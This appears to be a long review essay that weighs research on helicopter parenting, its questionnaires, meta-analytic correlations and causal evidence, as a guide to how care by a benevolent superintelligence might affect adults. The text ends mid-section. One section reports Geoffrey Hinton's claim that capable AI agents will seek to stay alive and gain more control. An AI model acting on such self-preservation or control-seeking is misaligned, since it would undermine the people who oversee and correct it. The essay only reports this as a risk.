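# Overparenting research as evidence about superintelligent care

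## What overparenting is, and why it is compared with care by a superintelligence

Superintelligent care is a hypothetical arrangement in which a well-meaning superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, foresees an adult's problems and solves them before the adult meets them. Nobody can yet study how such care affects people, but psychologists have studied parents who do something similar for sons and daughters who are nearly grown. They call this overparenting or helicopter parenting, meaning parental help, protection or control beyond what the child's age calls for. Some of their studies link it to anxiety, depression and low self-efficacy, which is weak belief in one's ability to succeed at a given task through one's own actions. One might therefore predict that adults in a superintelligence's care would develop the same problems.

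### What counts as overparenting

The image of the helicopter parent is older than the research on overparenting. In the psychologist Haim Ginott's *Between Parent and Teenager* (1969), a teenager complains that "Mother hovers over me like a helicopter". In *Between Parent & Teen*, an edited edition of the same book, Ginott writes that teenagers hear help as interference and advice as bossing because they need not to need their parents, who still need to be needed. He gives the example of fifteen-year-old Monroe, whose mother runs his errands, does all kinds of unnecessary things for him and watches him "like a hawk". Ginott worried mainly that such mothers cause resentment, because he thought dependence makes adolescents hostile.

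The claim that hovering leaves a child unfit for adult life came later. *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood* (Howard, Bota and Lamb, 2026) traces the term "helicopter parenting" to a 1990 parenting handbook, which warned that children whose parents rescued them would leave home and promptly fail at college. According to *Are Helicopter Parents Ruining Their Children's Lives?*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, the term caught on only when college administrators, teachers and coaches began to complain about parents who intruded where parents had once kept out. So the prediction was circulating under a catchy name before researchers had tested it.

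Researchers still disagree on how to define and measure overparenting. But Howard and colleagues found that everyone who has built a questionnaire relies on at least one of three criteria: involvement that limits the young person's autonomy, stepping in to solve an adult child's problems, and making decisions or doing things that the adult child should be able to manage alone.

Whether parenting is excessive depends on the child. Choosing clothes is ordinary parenting for a toddler but not for a twenty-year-old. According to *Helicopter parenting during emerging adulthood* (emerging adulthood is the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's name for the years from about 18 to 25 or 29), protection should shrink as a child grows less helpless. Involvement becomes overparenting only when it exceeds what the real dangers around the child and the child's own vulnerabilities, such as a disability, call for.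 *Perceived Helicopter Parenting and Learning Burnout in Chinese Adolescents* distinguishes overparenting from interest in a child's schooling, which can do good when it leaves the child in charge, and from psychological control, which works through guilt or the withdrawal of love.

In *Parental control and college students’ depressive symptoms*, students rated from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a lot") how true it was that "my mother/father makes important decisions for me", such as where to live, where to work and which classes to take. One questionnaire statement in *Adolescent Reports of Demanding and Responsive Features in Helicopter and Overprotective Parenting* describes a parent who "often takes over tasks without giving me the chance to try them myself first". In *The associations between intensive mothering beliefs, maternal overparenting behavior and Chinese preschoolers' behavioral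 problems*, mothers rated twelve statements about anticipatory problem solving, which means solving a problem for someone before they face it. One was about helping the child avoid any trouble they might meet in the world.

A superintelligent caregiver would constantly solve people's problems before they arose, so it matters how young adults see this kind of help. Howard and colleagues gave 1,222 people aged 18 to 25 a short description of helicopter parenting and asked each how well ten statements, drawn at random from a pool of 54, fitted it. Participants rated "My parent tries to solve problems for me before I experience them" as a good fit, but also rated it highly as an attempt to be supportive. Howard and colleagues sorted most of the other statements into either clear helicopter parenting, motivated by control or fear of failure, or ordinary support, but this one fitted neither group.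 Young adults apparently find such help both intrusive and kind. For 12 of the 54 statements, participants whose own parents had done the thing described in the past year were less inclined to call it helicopter parenting.

The extreme behaviors were rare. Only 3.6 percent of those who answered the question said that a parent had intervened with their boss or co-workers in the past year, while 91.6 percent had parents who gave them advice. The research is therefore mostly about parents who fall far short of solving everything for their children.

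### The psychology and statistics behind the studies

Researchers often explain the harm with self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan introduced in 1985 and which holds that people have three psychological needs. *From the nest to the world* (Yilmaz, Artan and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomy as the ability to make decisions on one's own initiative, competence as the belief that one can succeed, and relatedness as the feeling of belonging and being able to connect with others. Autonomy is compatible with accepting help, since a person can freely choose to ask for it. Competence is similar to self-efficacy, but self-efficacy concerns a particular task. A father who settles his daughter's quarrel with her landlord without asking her may reduce both her autonomy and her sense of competence, because she did not choose the solution or find out that she could have managed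 it. He may not harm relatedness, and one of the definitions that Howard and colleagues collected even makes high warmth part of helicopter parenting.

Yilmaz and colleagues also ran a common type of study, a one-time questionnaire. They posted it on social media, and 800 Turkish adults aged 18 to 45 filled it in. Those who remembered more helicopter parenting from childhood reported less self-determination and more fear of intimacy.

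The study found two correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when they rise together exactly along a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Across Howard and colleagues' 54 statements, the better a statement fitted the description of helicopter parenting, the more participants saw a wish to control behind it (*r* = 0.94), and the less they saw a wish to support (*r* = −0.56). Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, about 88 percent for control and 31 percent for support.

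Even a strong correlation doesn't show what caused it. Yilmaz and colleagues word their hypothesis as an *effect* of helicopter parenting on self-determination, but their data would look the same if hesitant children had drawn more help from their parents, which is called reverse causation. The data would also look the same if an anxious household had produced both the helicopter parenting and the low self-determination, or if unhappy adults remember their parents more harshly than contented ones do.

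Surveying the same people twice helps somewhat, because it shows what came first. In *A Cross-Lagged Study of Helicopter Parenting, Parent–Child Conflict, and Adolescents’ Short Video Addiction*, more helicopter parenting at one survey predicted more conflict with parents at the next, and more conflict predicted more helicopter parenting, so influence may run both ways. But the adolescents reported on both, and those with a negative view of their family could have rated both higher.

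One more distinction matters a good deal. Suppose a researcher asks the same families every month how much the parents help and how anxious the child is. The help that family *f* gives in month *t* is then the family's own average plus that month's departure from it:

$$h_{ft} = \bar{h}_f + d_{ft}$$

A between-family comparison uses each family's averages to test whether children are more anxious in families that generally help a lot than in families that generally help little. A within-family comparison uses departures from those averages to test whether a given child is more anxious than usual when the parents help more than usual. The two comparisons can give different or even opposite results. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

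A within-family comparison follows the same family over time, so it removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as the child's inherited temperament. It does not remove reverse causation, since parents may help more because the child is having a bad month. Still, it matches the prediction about superintelligence more closely than a comparison between families does, because that prediction concerns what would happen to people when their care changed.

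### Who compares AI with a parent

The best-known comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, and that humans should therefore give up trying to dominate such systems (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so he wants developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. He thinks most of these AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want us to die.

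Hinton has repeated the idea through 2026. At a conference in Toronto, he wanted people to think of "AIs as our mothers and us as the babies", and called the proposal the best he could do so far, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he said that a mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. He argued that a superintelligence able to rewrite its own code should be built to feel the same way, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports. He also thinks it much more than possible that systems far better than humans at practically any intellectual task will appear within the next decade. Nobody has a reliable method for installing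 a maternal instinct in such systems, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes.

Hinton's concern is human survival. In Toronto he said that, since powerful AI is coming, people must somehow ensure that it "doesn't want to kill us". He also mentioned growth, on a slide in the same talk about an AI that wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". But his argument does not depend on how the care would affect the people who received it.

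Hinton's choice of a baby also obscures the problem of overparenting. A baby can do almost nothing for itself, so even total care is not overparenting. In his picture, the mother responds after the baby cries, whereas an overparenting parent often acts before the child cries. Overparenting becomes a concern because the people in a superintelligence's care would be adults, who can do a great deal for themselves, even if they do it poorly by the caregiver's standards.

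Hinton's critics have mostly raised other objections. In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Marie Boran (2026) argues that the metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women, and she would rather have governance and accountability. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that maternal instincts depend on a physiology that computers lack. The criticism in her article closest to overparenting comes from the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency".

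Jeff Frank, a professor of education, thinks that people who hand their decisions to an AI assistant will lose confidence in their own judgment, and that this is bad for them even when the decisions are good. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risks of Infantilization* (2023), he compares them to a friend who cannot choose a lunch place, a haircut or a career without checking with their partner. If he is right, a caregiver's good intentions would not prevent the harm. He relies on this analogy and on Kant's idea that becoming an adult means thinking for oneself, and he offers no data. A *Psychology Today* essay from September 2025 used the parenting researchers' own term, asking whether AI will become a helicopter parent. One reply is that a superintelligence could behave like a parent who steps back.

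### The argument in premises

Using the parenting studies to predict what superintelligent care would do takes an argument of roughly this form:

1. Overparenting harms young adults: it leaves them more anxious, more depressed or less sure of their abilities than they would otherwise have been.
2. It does so through certain mechanisms, for instance by depriving them of practice at solving problems, or by making them feel controlled.
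3. Care by a benevolent superintelligence would set off the same mechanisms in grown adults.
4. Therefore such care would harm them.

The argument depends heavily on which mechanisms premise 2 includes. Yilmaz and colleagues mention one in which a hovering parent teaches the child, without saying so, that the world is dangerous. A calm and well-informed caregiver might cause little harm if that were the main mechanism, but if most of the harm came from lost practice, it would hardly matter who solved the person's problems. The conclusion also doesn't rule out that care that harmed people in these ways could leave them better off overall, for example by curing their diseases. If premise 1 is false, superintelligent care might still be harmful for reasons unrelated to parenting.

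The next two sections address premise 1, first how strongly overparenting is associated with anxiety and low self-efficacy, then whether it causes them. The section on later independence in emerging adulthood also bears on this premise, because some of what researchers count as harm may only be a slower transition to adulthood. Two sections address premise 2, one on what happens when someone else solves the problem and one on when people experience help as control and when as support. The sections on what carries over from parents to a superintelligence and on whether a superintelligence could avoid the harm by holding back test premise 3.

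## How helicopter parenting is measured, and how strongly it goes with anxiety and low self-efficacy

The evidence that overparenting harms young adults comes mostly from one-time surveys in which college students answer questions about their parents and themselves. *Helicopter Parenting and Perceived Overcontrol by Emerging Adults* (2020) has a typical design, with data collected at one point in time from 282 American undergraduates. Their average age was just under 20, and 71 percent were women.

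### How a typical study works

In a study of this kind, each student rates a list of statements about a parent, for example that the parent steps in to solve the student's problems. The ratings might run from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 or 7 (strong agreement), and the researchers average them into one helicopter-parenting score per student. The same student then rates statements about feeling sad, hopeless or worried, which give scores for depression and anxiety. Some studies also measure general self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to cope with difficulties in general rather than with one particular task. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the parenting score and each of the other scores.

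A student can have a high depression score without having a depressive disorder. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 44 studies, most of them of this kind, and excluded any whose participants had diagnosed psychiatric disorders. The correlations are therefore mostly about whether some students feel somewhat worse than others, and much less about who becomes ill.

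In all but five of the studies that Hu and colleagues list, only the students answered, not their parents, so the parenting score measures what students think their parents do.

### Sixteen questionnaires and no agreed definition

Howard and colleagues count at least 16 questionnaires for helicopter parenting or overparenting. The teams that wrote the early ones took their statements from press reports, the scholarly literature and their own intuition. Most then judged a questionnaire by whether people's answers to its statements were correlated. Correlated answers show that the statements have something in common, but not that the common factor is overparenting.

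The statements cover very different things. Some describe a parent who intervenes with the student's employers or professors, which is close to the popular picture of a helicopter parent. Others describe a parent who looks for jobs for the student, overreacts to the student's bad experiences, or feels like a bad parent when the student makes poor choices. One statement, written for parents to answer, is about helping with transportation. One questionnaire has a group of statements about giving advice and talking with children about their interests. A student with an affectionate, talkative mother could therefore score high on that questionnaire and low on another.

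Howard and colleagues had young adults rate how well 54 of these statements fitted a description of helicopter parenting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings ran from 1.47 to 4.48. Participants gave high ratings to statements about supervising the young person's every move or deciding whom they may date, and low ratings to statements about buying groceries, asking about the young person's job, or saying calming things when the young person is anxious. The researchers classed 25 statements as good descriptions of helicopter parenting and suggested dropping ten others. Five of the six source questionnaires contained at least one of those ten.

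For 25 of the 54 statements, more than half of the participants thought the behavior counted as helicopter parenting only if it happened very often. A parent's call to check that a student is awake may be welcome on the morning of an early flight but intrusive every day. Students asked only whether they agree that a parent does this may give the same answer in both cases.

A different problem with the statements that fit best is that many describe things few parents do. If a questionnaire covers mostly rare behaviors, most students score near the bottom and researchers can't tell them apart. Howard and colleagues compare this to testing first-graders' reading with eighth-grade texts. They also cite a study that used five existing questionnaires, in which the average score was below the midpoint on all five and only 2.2 out of 7 on one. They argue that such lopsided scores can hide real correlations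 and produce spurious ones.

The choice of statements can even change the direction of a result. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, only statements about limiting autonomy consistently predicted more difficulty managing emotions, while statements about seeking information, such as a parent liking updates on the student's daily life, predicted less. An average over studies that used different questionnaires may therefore mix harmful parenting with harmless or helpful parenting.

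### The pooled correlations

Hu and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and generally gives larger ones more weight. They searched Chinese and English-language databases and included studies published from 2003 to 2023, with 21,607 participants in all. The average correlation with overparenting was 0.20 for depression and 0.16 for anxiety. About 83 percent of the pooled data was cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time, and about 86 percent came from emerging adults.

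Zhang and Ji (2023), in *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms*, pooled 52 articles with 20,357 participants and found slightly weaker correlations, 0.15 with depression and 0.14 with anxiety. The correlation was 0.19 with a mixed group of other symptoms that includes stress, worry and trouble regulating emotions. Two systematic reviews from 2022, by Cui and colleagues and by Vigdal and Brønnick, had already linked overparenting to such symptoms, but Zhang and Ji thought the findings were mixed enough to need a pooled estimate.

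*Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) pooled 111 results from 53 studies. Young adults with more helicopter parenting had lower self-efficacy, adjusted less well to academic work and were worse at regulating themselves, with small to moderate effects. *Helikopter Ebeveynlik ile Genel Öz-Yeterlik Arasındaki İlişkinin Sistematik Gözden Geçirilmesi ve Meta-Analizi* (Asıcı, 2026) looked only at general self-efficacy and found an average correlation of −0.15 across 13 studies with 4,473 participants, nearly all of them university students. The 13 studies used ten different questionnaires to measure helicopter parenting.

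| Measured in the young person | Meta-analysis | Studies | Average *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Hu and colleagues | 32 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Depression | Zhang and Ji | 38 | 0.15 | 0.12 to 0.19 |
| Anxiety | Hu and colleagues | 34 | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Anxiety | Zhang and Ji | 30 | 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Stress, worry and other distress | Zhang and Ji | 21 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
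| General self-efficacy | Asıcı | 13 | −0.15 | −0.20 to −0.10 |
| Life satisfaction | Hu and colleagues | 13 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Subjective well-being | Hu and colleagues | 3 | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The 95% interval is the range of average correlations that fit the data reasonably well. It accounts for chance but not for flaws that the studies share.

The two teams' figures for anxiety and depression agree well, but they are not independent. Judging by country and sample size, more than half of the studies in Hu and colleagues' list are also in Zhang and Ji's. Some studies report several correlations from the same students, for instance one for mothers and one for fathers. Zhang and Ji used a statistical model that allows for the similarity between such correlations. Hu and colleagues seem to have counted many students more than once, since their samples for depression (31,855) and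 anxiety (37,872) are both larger than their total number of participants. Their intervals are therefore probably too narrow, and 0.15 is the safer estimate for depression.

Even that may be too high, because researchers sometimes leave weak results unpublished, which inflates the average of the published ones. One sign of this is that small studies find larger correlations than big ones, a pattern that Egger's test checks for. Zhang and Ji found it for all three of their outcomes and concluded that the true correlations might be smaller. But in their data on anxiety, unpublished work such as theses had a higher average correlation (0.19) than published work (0.11), the opposite of what one would expect if weak results were simply going unpublished. They suspect that lower-quality studies exaggerate the link.

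Hu and colleagues found lopsidedness for anxiety but not for depression. They corrected for it with trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the set is balanced. Adding 11 raised the correlation for anxiety from 0.16 to 0.19. This is odd, because their test result suggests that the small studies had the larger correlations, and correcting for that should have lowered the average. The uncorrected 0.16 seems the better figure to use. Asıcı found no sign of publication bias for self-efficacy, but with only 14 results the test could easily miss it.

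The results behind these averages also vary widely. In Hu and colleagues' data on depression and anxiety, more than 90 percent of the variation between results is due to something other than chance. Howard and colleagues point out that only 22 percent of the associations in Zhang and Ji's meta-analysis differed significantly from zero. Some of those null results are unsurprising, since a study needs roughly 350 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, and many had fewer. But null results also occur in larger samples. *Helicopter parenting is unrelated to student success and well-being* (Howard, Alexander and Dunn, 2020) surveyed 460 first-year students in September and December and found no relationship with either outcome.

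### More satisfied as well as more depressed

The correlation of 0.09 with life satisfaction means that young people with more overparenting were slightly more satisfied with their lives. It is easy to misread because Hu and colleagues list it in their abstract with the correlations for anxiety and depression, as if all three were signs of harm. The positive link comes from the non-Western samples, where the correlation was 0.15. In American and other Western samples, the link was either negative or too weak to distinguish from zero.

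The abstract also gives 0.09 for subjective well-being, but the results section and results table both give −0.01. The abstract's figure is probably an error, and with only three studies neither estimate would be very reliable.

### When parents do the rating

Zhang and Ji compared studies in which young people rated the parenting with studies in which parents rated it. The average correlation with depression was 0.18 when the young people did the rating but 0.01 when the parents did. For anxiety, the averages were 0.16 and 0.01. Just 23 of the 133 results for depression came from parents' ratings, but the interval for those runs only from −0.10 to 0.11, so parents' accounts of their own parenting hardly predict how depressed their children are.

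One explanation is that parents describe their own behavior too kindly. Another is that distressed young people see ordinary parenting as intrusive, which would produce a correlation even if their parents behaved like everyone else's. The same behavior may also harm some young people and not others, depending on how they experience it. Zhang and Ji checked whether correlations were higher when one person rated both the parenting and the symptoms, and found no significant difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that the link comes only from people answering both sets of questions in the same mood.

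In a few studies, parents also rated their children's symptoms. Parents who reported more overparenting saw slightly fewer symptoms in their children, with correlations of −0.12 for depression and −0.13 for anxiety. Each correlation is based on only four results.

### Differences by age, parent and culture

If overparenting does harm by limiting independence, its link with problems such as anxiety should be stronger in older children, who want more independence. Hu and colleagues found this for anxiety, with a correlation of 0.175 in adults and 0.113 in adolescents. Zhang and Ji also expected a stronger link at older ages but didn't find one. In Asıcı's meta-analysis, the negative correlation with self-efficacy grew stronger by about 0.04 for each additional year in a sample's average age. But Asıcı warns against giving this much weight, since only 11 studies reported an average age and most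 participants were about the same age. The youngest of those samples was also Chinese and the oldest American, so it is hard to separate the effect of age from that of culture.

None of these comparisons extends far into adulthood. The average age in the studies Zhang and Ji pooled never exceeded 25.56, and most of the adults were students. Nearly half of the studies didn't report how well off the families were, and none had a sample from poor families. So we can learn very little from the pooled data about forty-year-olds whose problems someone else solves.

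Both meta-analyses found a stronger link with anxiety for overparenting by mothers than by fathers. Zhang and Ji put the correlation at 0.16 for mothers and 0.10 for fathers, but found no significant difference between the parents for depression. Hu and colleagues write in their discussion that mothers' overparenting also had the stronger link with depression, but in their analysis that link differed significantly only by age. About 79 percent of the data they pooled didn't distinguish between mothers and fathers.

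Culture made no significant difference to the links with anxiety or depression in either meta-analysis. Asıcı did find a difference for self-efficacy, with a correlation of −0.19 in nine American samples and −0.10 in five samples from Korea, India, China and Turkey. These comparisons divide the world into two or three blocks, and results varied more within Asıcı's non-American group than within the American one. They are therefore limited evidence that overparenting does less damage where people expect parents to be closely involved, an idea that a later section examines. Zhang and Ji also found stronger links with all three of their outcomes in samples with a larger share of racial minority students, but a third of their studies didn't report this share, and most of those that did were North American.

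### How much a correlation of 0.20 amounts to

The highest correlation with depression is 0.20. Its square is 0.04, so differences in helicopter parenting go along with 4 percent of the variation in depression scores. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 percent.

It may be easier to picture this with 1,000 students. Suppose we divide them at the median, the middle score, into 500 with more helicopter parenting and 500 with less, and then divide them again into a more depressed half and a less depressed half. If the two measures had nothing to do with each other, about 250 of the 500 students with more helicopter parenting would be in the more depressed half. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the share is

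$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.20, about 56 percent of the students with more helicopter parenting (about 282 of 500) would be in the more depressed half, compared with about 218 of the other 500.

People often describe a correlation of 0.20 as a split of 60 percent against 40 percent. This is correct only if researchers calculated the correlation after sorting everyone into high and low groups. The meta-analyses mostly pool correlations between full scores, so for them 60 against 40 exaggerates the difference.

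We can infer very little about one person from the correlation. Suppose a student's helicopter-parenting score is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84 percent of students. (A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average.) The best guess for her depression score is 0.2 standard deviations above average, higher than about 58 percent of students. But the uncertainty around that guess is 0.98 standard deviations, only 2 percent less than if we didn't know her parenting score. Nobody could tell from that score whether she is depressed. If she is, she can't conclude from the correlation that her parents are the reason, even if overparenting does cause some depression in general.

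The true link could be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because random measurement error weakens a correlation. If 80 percent of the variation in each score were real and the rest were random error, a true correlation of 0.25 would be measured as 0.20. Even a correlation of 0.25 would account for only about 6 percent of the variation, and some of the other problems, such as depressed students judging their parents more harshly, would make the measured link stronger than the true one.

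A weak correlation can still matter in a large population or at the extremes, and Asıcı cites the psychologists Funder and Ozer's warning against dismissing small effects. With a correlation of 0.20 and bell-shaped scores, about 10 percent of students with average helicopter parenting would be among the most depressed tenth of all students, compared with about 18 percent of those two standard deviations above the average and about 4 percent of those two standard deviations below it. But this calculation assumes that depression rises with helicopter parenting at a constant rate, and few students have parents extreme enough to test that at the high end. A caregiver who solved nearly every problem would be more extreme still, and the harm might level off or become much worse.

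## Whether the parenting causes the harm

Students who report more helicopter parenting are slightly more anxious and depressed on average, but several processes could produce that pattern. The parenting may cause the distress. The distress may also cause the parenting, as when a mother makes phone calls for an eighteen-year-old who panics before them. Parents also pass on genes that make anxiety more likely, and anxious parents may be more inclined to hover, so their children might have been anxious even if the parents had kept away. Or a gloomy mood may lead students to rate both their parents and themselves more negatively.

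All of these could be true of the same family. The correlation can also understate the harm. Parents who hover may be unusually warm or rich, and if warmth or money protects their children, hovering will look less harmful than it is.

### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

The simplest test would be to make some parents, chosen at random, hover over their children and compare those children with the rest a few years later, but nobody could do this. Ahmadzadeh, Schoeler and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Genetically Informed Research*, similarly point out that assigning children to anxious parents at random would be neither feasible nor ethical. But researchers can take parents who already help too much and randomly assign some of them to a course that teaches them to help less. The children of parents who take the course will then have similar genes,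 temperaments and earlier problems, on average, to the children of those who don't. If one group ends up less anxious by more than chance would explain, the course is the likely reason.

Other designs address some of these explanations, but not all. If an observer or the parent rates the parenting, the student's mood can't affect the ratings of both the parenting and the harm. Comparing the same family over time removes the effect of genes, since those don't change. Twin and adoption studies can separate the effects of shared genes from those of a shared environment.

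Measuring parenting before symptoms doesn't show that the parenting caused them. In *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students*, Chinese students who reported more helicopter parenting at the first of three surveys had more depressive symptoms at the third. The later symptoms can't have caused the earlier parenting, but some of those students may have been depressed all along, and their parents may have been helping more for that reason.

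### Sixteen reports from the same students

*Helicopter Parenting and Youth Affective Well-Being* (Wang, Boele and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at what happens inside families. It followed 350 first-year students at one Hong Kong university from September 2020 to April 2021. Most were 17 to 19 years old. They received a short questionnaire by phone every two weeks, 16 in all, and completed an average of 15.3, a very high rate for a study of this kind.

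Each time, students rated how often in the past week their mothers had done each of 11 things, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very often"). These fell into four groups: giving advice and managing the student's feelings, anticipatory problem solving, keeping track of the student's daily life, and stressing schoolwork. The students also rated two statements about each of autonomy, relatedness and competence, and said how often they had felt happy, relaxed, sad, anxious and so on.

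Between 54 and 69 percent of the variation in these scores came from lasting differences between families. Wang and colleagues set that part aside and asked what followed when a mother did more than she usually did. Their model had two steps. Let *H*, *A* and *M* stand for helicopter parenting, autonomy satisfaction and negative mood, each as a departure from the family's own average, and let *t* count the two-week periods. Leaving out random error, a simplified version is

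$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + a H_{t-1}$$

$$M_t = \psi M_{t-1} + b A_{t-1} + c H_{t-2}$$

φ is the share of a dip in autonomy that remains two weeks later, and ψ is the share of a rise in bad mood that remains after the same interval. The number *a* is the change in autonomy that follows more hovering than usual, and *b* is the change in mood that follows a change in autonomy. Their product, *ab*, is the part of hovering's effect on mood that passes through autonomy, and *c* is any effect that bypasses it.

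When a mother hovered one standard deviation more than was usual for her, her child's autonomy satisfaction two weeks later was slightly lower than usual, by about 0.03 standard deviations (standardized β ≈ −0.03). In the original units, a one-point rise on the five-point helicopter scale preceded a drop of about 0.04 points on the six-point autonomy scale. The result for relatedness was almost identical.

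Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of helicopter parenting on late adolescents' sense of competence, and they suggest it may have little effect. But the estimate for competence was about −0.03, as it was for autonomy. The 95% interval for autonomy (−0.082 to −0.005) narrowly excluded zero, and the one for competence (−0.073 to 0.003) narrowly included it. Results this close are poor evidence that helicopter parenting lowers autonomy satisfaction but not the sense of competence.

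Helicopter parenting had no significant total effect on positive mood (β = −0.009) or negative mood (β = 0.008) four weeks later. Wang and colleagues did detect an indirect effect on negative mood through autonomy (*a* = −0.042, *b* = −0.027, in the original units). A mother who hovered one point more than usual would lower her child's autonomy satisfaction and thereby raise the child's negative mood by about 0.001 points on a five-point scale, too little to notice.

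Wang and colleagues reply that small effects may matter if they pile up over time. Whether they do depends on φ. If a mother permanently raised her level of hovering by one standard deviation, the dip in autonomy satisfaction would grow each fortnight until it leveled off at

$$\frac{a}{1-\phi}$$

If half of each dip lasted until the next fortnight, the permanent dip would be about 0.07 standard deviations. If 80 percent lasted, it would be about 0.17, which is no longer negligible. But both estimates assume that people never get used to the extra help, and 16 reports over one academic year aren't enough to test that. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects on mood fade as young people adapt.

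Within the same fortnight, however, students whose mothers hovered more than usual reported both more positive mood (β = 0.12) and more negative mood (β = 0.13) than usual. They also felt slightly closer to other people, but two weeks later they felt slightly less close than usual. Wang and colleagues suspect that students felt both relief that a parent had dealt with a problem and distress at the intrusion. But a week with an exam and a party might also bring more worry, more fun and more help from a mother, without the help having caused either feeling.

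Wang and colleagues also analyzed the four groups of behavior separately. Anticipatory problem solving, which a superintelligent caregiver would do most, predicted lower autonomy satisfaction two weeks later, as did giving advice and managing feelings. Stressing schoolwork predicted lower relatedness, and none of the four predicted lower competence. These analyses were exploratory and tested 12 combinations of behavior and need, so some results may be due to chance. Only two of the 11 questions were about anticipatory problem solving.

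The mothers answered the same questions about themselves. Their answers agreed only loosely with their children's, with a correlation of 0.38 between families and 0.12 within them. But when a mother reported hovering more than usual, her child later reported more negative mood than usual. A student's tendency to answer everything gloomily couldn't produce that link, because the mother rated the hovering. This is some evidence that the correlation doesn't come entirely from one person rating both hovering and mood.

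*The Parental Overprotection Scale* (Clarke, Cooper and Creswell, 2013) reports similar evidence from families with preschoolers. Parents' answers to a questionnaire about protecting their children agreed with observers' ratings and predicted changes in the children's anxiety. But Zhang and Ji found almost no correlation between overparenting and anxiety or depression when parents did the rating, so the evidence from parents' reports is mixed.

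The mothers' reports also complicate the explanation based on psychological needs, because they predicted negative mood but not through autonomy, relatedness or competence. The students' reports showed an effect through autonomy and relatedness but no total effect on mood. The evidence would be stronger if the same reports supported both the harm and the explanation for it.

Wang and colleagues report only effects of the mother's behavior on the student's feelings, so reverse causation is still possible. A student who is losing confidence over several weeks might prompt more help from their mother early on and feel worse later. Approaching exams could produce the same pattern. The pandemic also kept every student at home throughout the study, and Wang and colleagues warn that mothers may have become more involved and students more sensitive about their autonomy. Their model estimates one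 average effect for all families, which could hide harm in some and benefit in others.

### Anxiety and overparenting over several school years

*Overparenting, Parent-Child Conflict and Anxiety among Chinese Adolescents* (Leung, 2021) tested both directions of influence at once. It surveyed 1,074 students from 14 Hong Kong secondary schools three times, starting when their average age was about 12 and a half. The surveys were meant to be a year apart, but the pandemic delayed the last one until most of the students were in tenth grade. The students rated their fathers and mothers separately on 42 statements about overparenting, and rated their conflict with each parent and their own anxiety.

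Leung expected overparenting to cause quarrels and quarrels to cause anxiety. But an anxious adolescent might also lose her temper, quarrel with her mother and get more supervision as a result. Leung found both patterns for mothers.

| Earlier measure | Later measure | β |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's overparenting, first survey | Conflict with mother, second survey | 0.11 |
| Conflict with mother, second survey | Adolescent's anxiety, third survey | 0.06 |
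| Adolescent's anxiety, first survey | Conflict with mother, second survey | 0.06 |
| Conflict with mother, second survey | Mother's overparenting, third survey | 0.05 |

Multiplying along each chain gives an effect of about 0.007 from overparenting to anxiety and 0.003 from anxiety to overparenting, both too small for the difference to mean much. The plain correlations are more informative. A mother's overparenting at the first survey correlated at 0.09 with her child's anxiety at the third, and the child's anxiety at the first survey correlated at 0.10 with her overparenting at the third. By those figures, a child's anxiety predicts later overparenting about as well as overparenting predicts later anxiety.

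Fathers' overparenting at the first survey had no correlation with anxiety at the third. Leung thinks this is because mothers do more of the child-rearing in Chinese families.

The analysis doesn't separate differences between families from changes within them, so a lasting family trait could explain part of either chain. For example, an irritable temperament that runs in the family might lead to quarrels, anxiety and close supervision year after year. Because the adolescents answered all the questions themselves, the one-reporter objection applies to Leung's results but not to the Hong Kong mothers' reports.

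### What twins and adopted children add

Twin studies start from the fact that identical twins share all their genes, whereas fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably influence it. In the simplest version, the heritability of a trait, meaning the share of its variation that goes along with genetic differences, is twice the gap between the two correlations:

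$$h^2 = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

*Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control?* (2010) reports a study of 530 eight-year-old twins and their mothers. Researchers watched them work on an Etch A Sketch, a drawing toy with knobs, and rated how much each mother took control. The children rated their own anxiety. Those whose mothers showed "extreme control" reported more anxiety than the others, so the link did not depend on the same person rating both.

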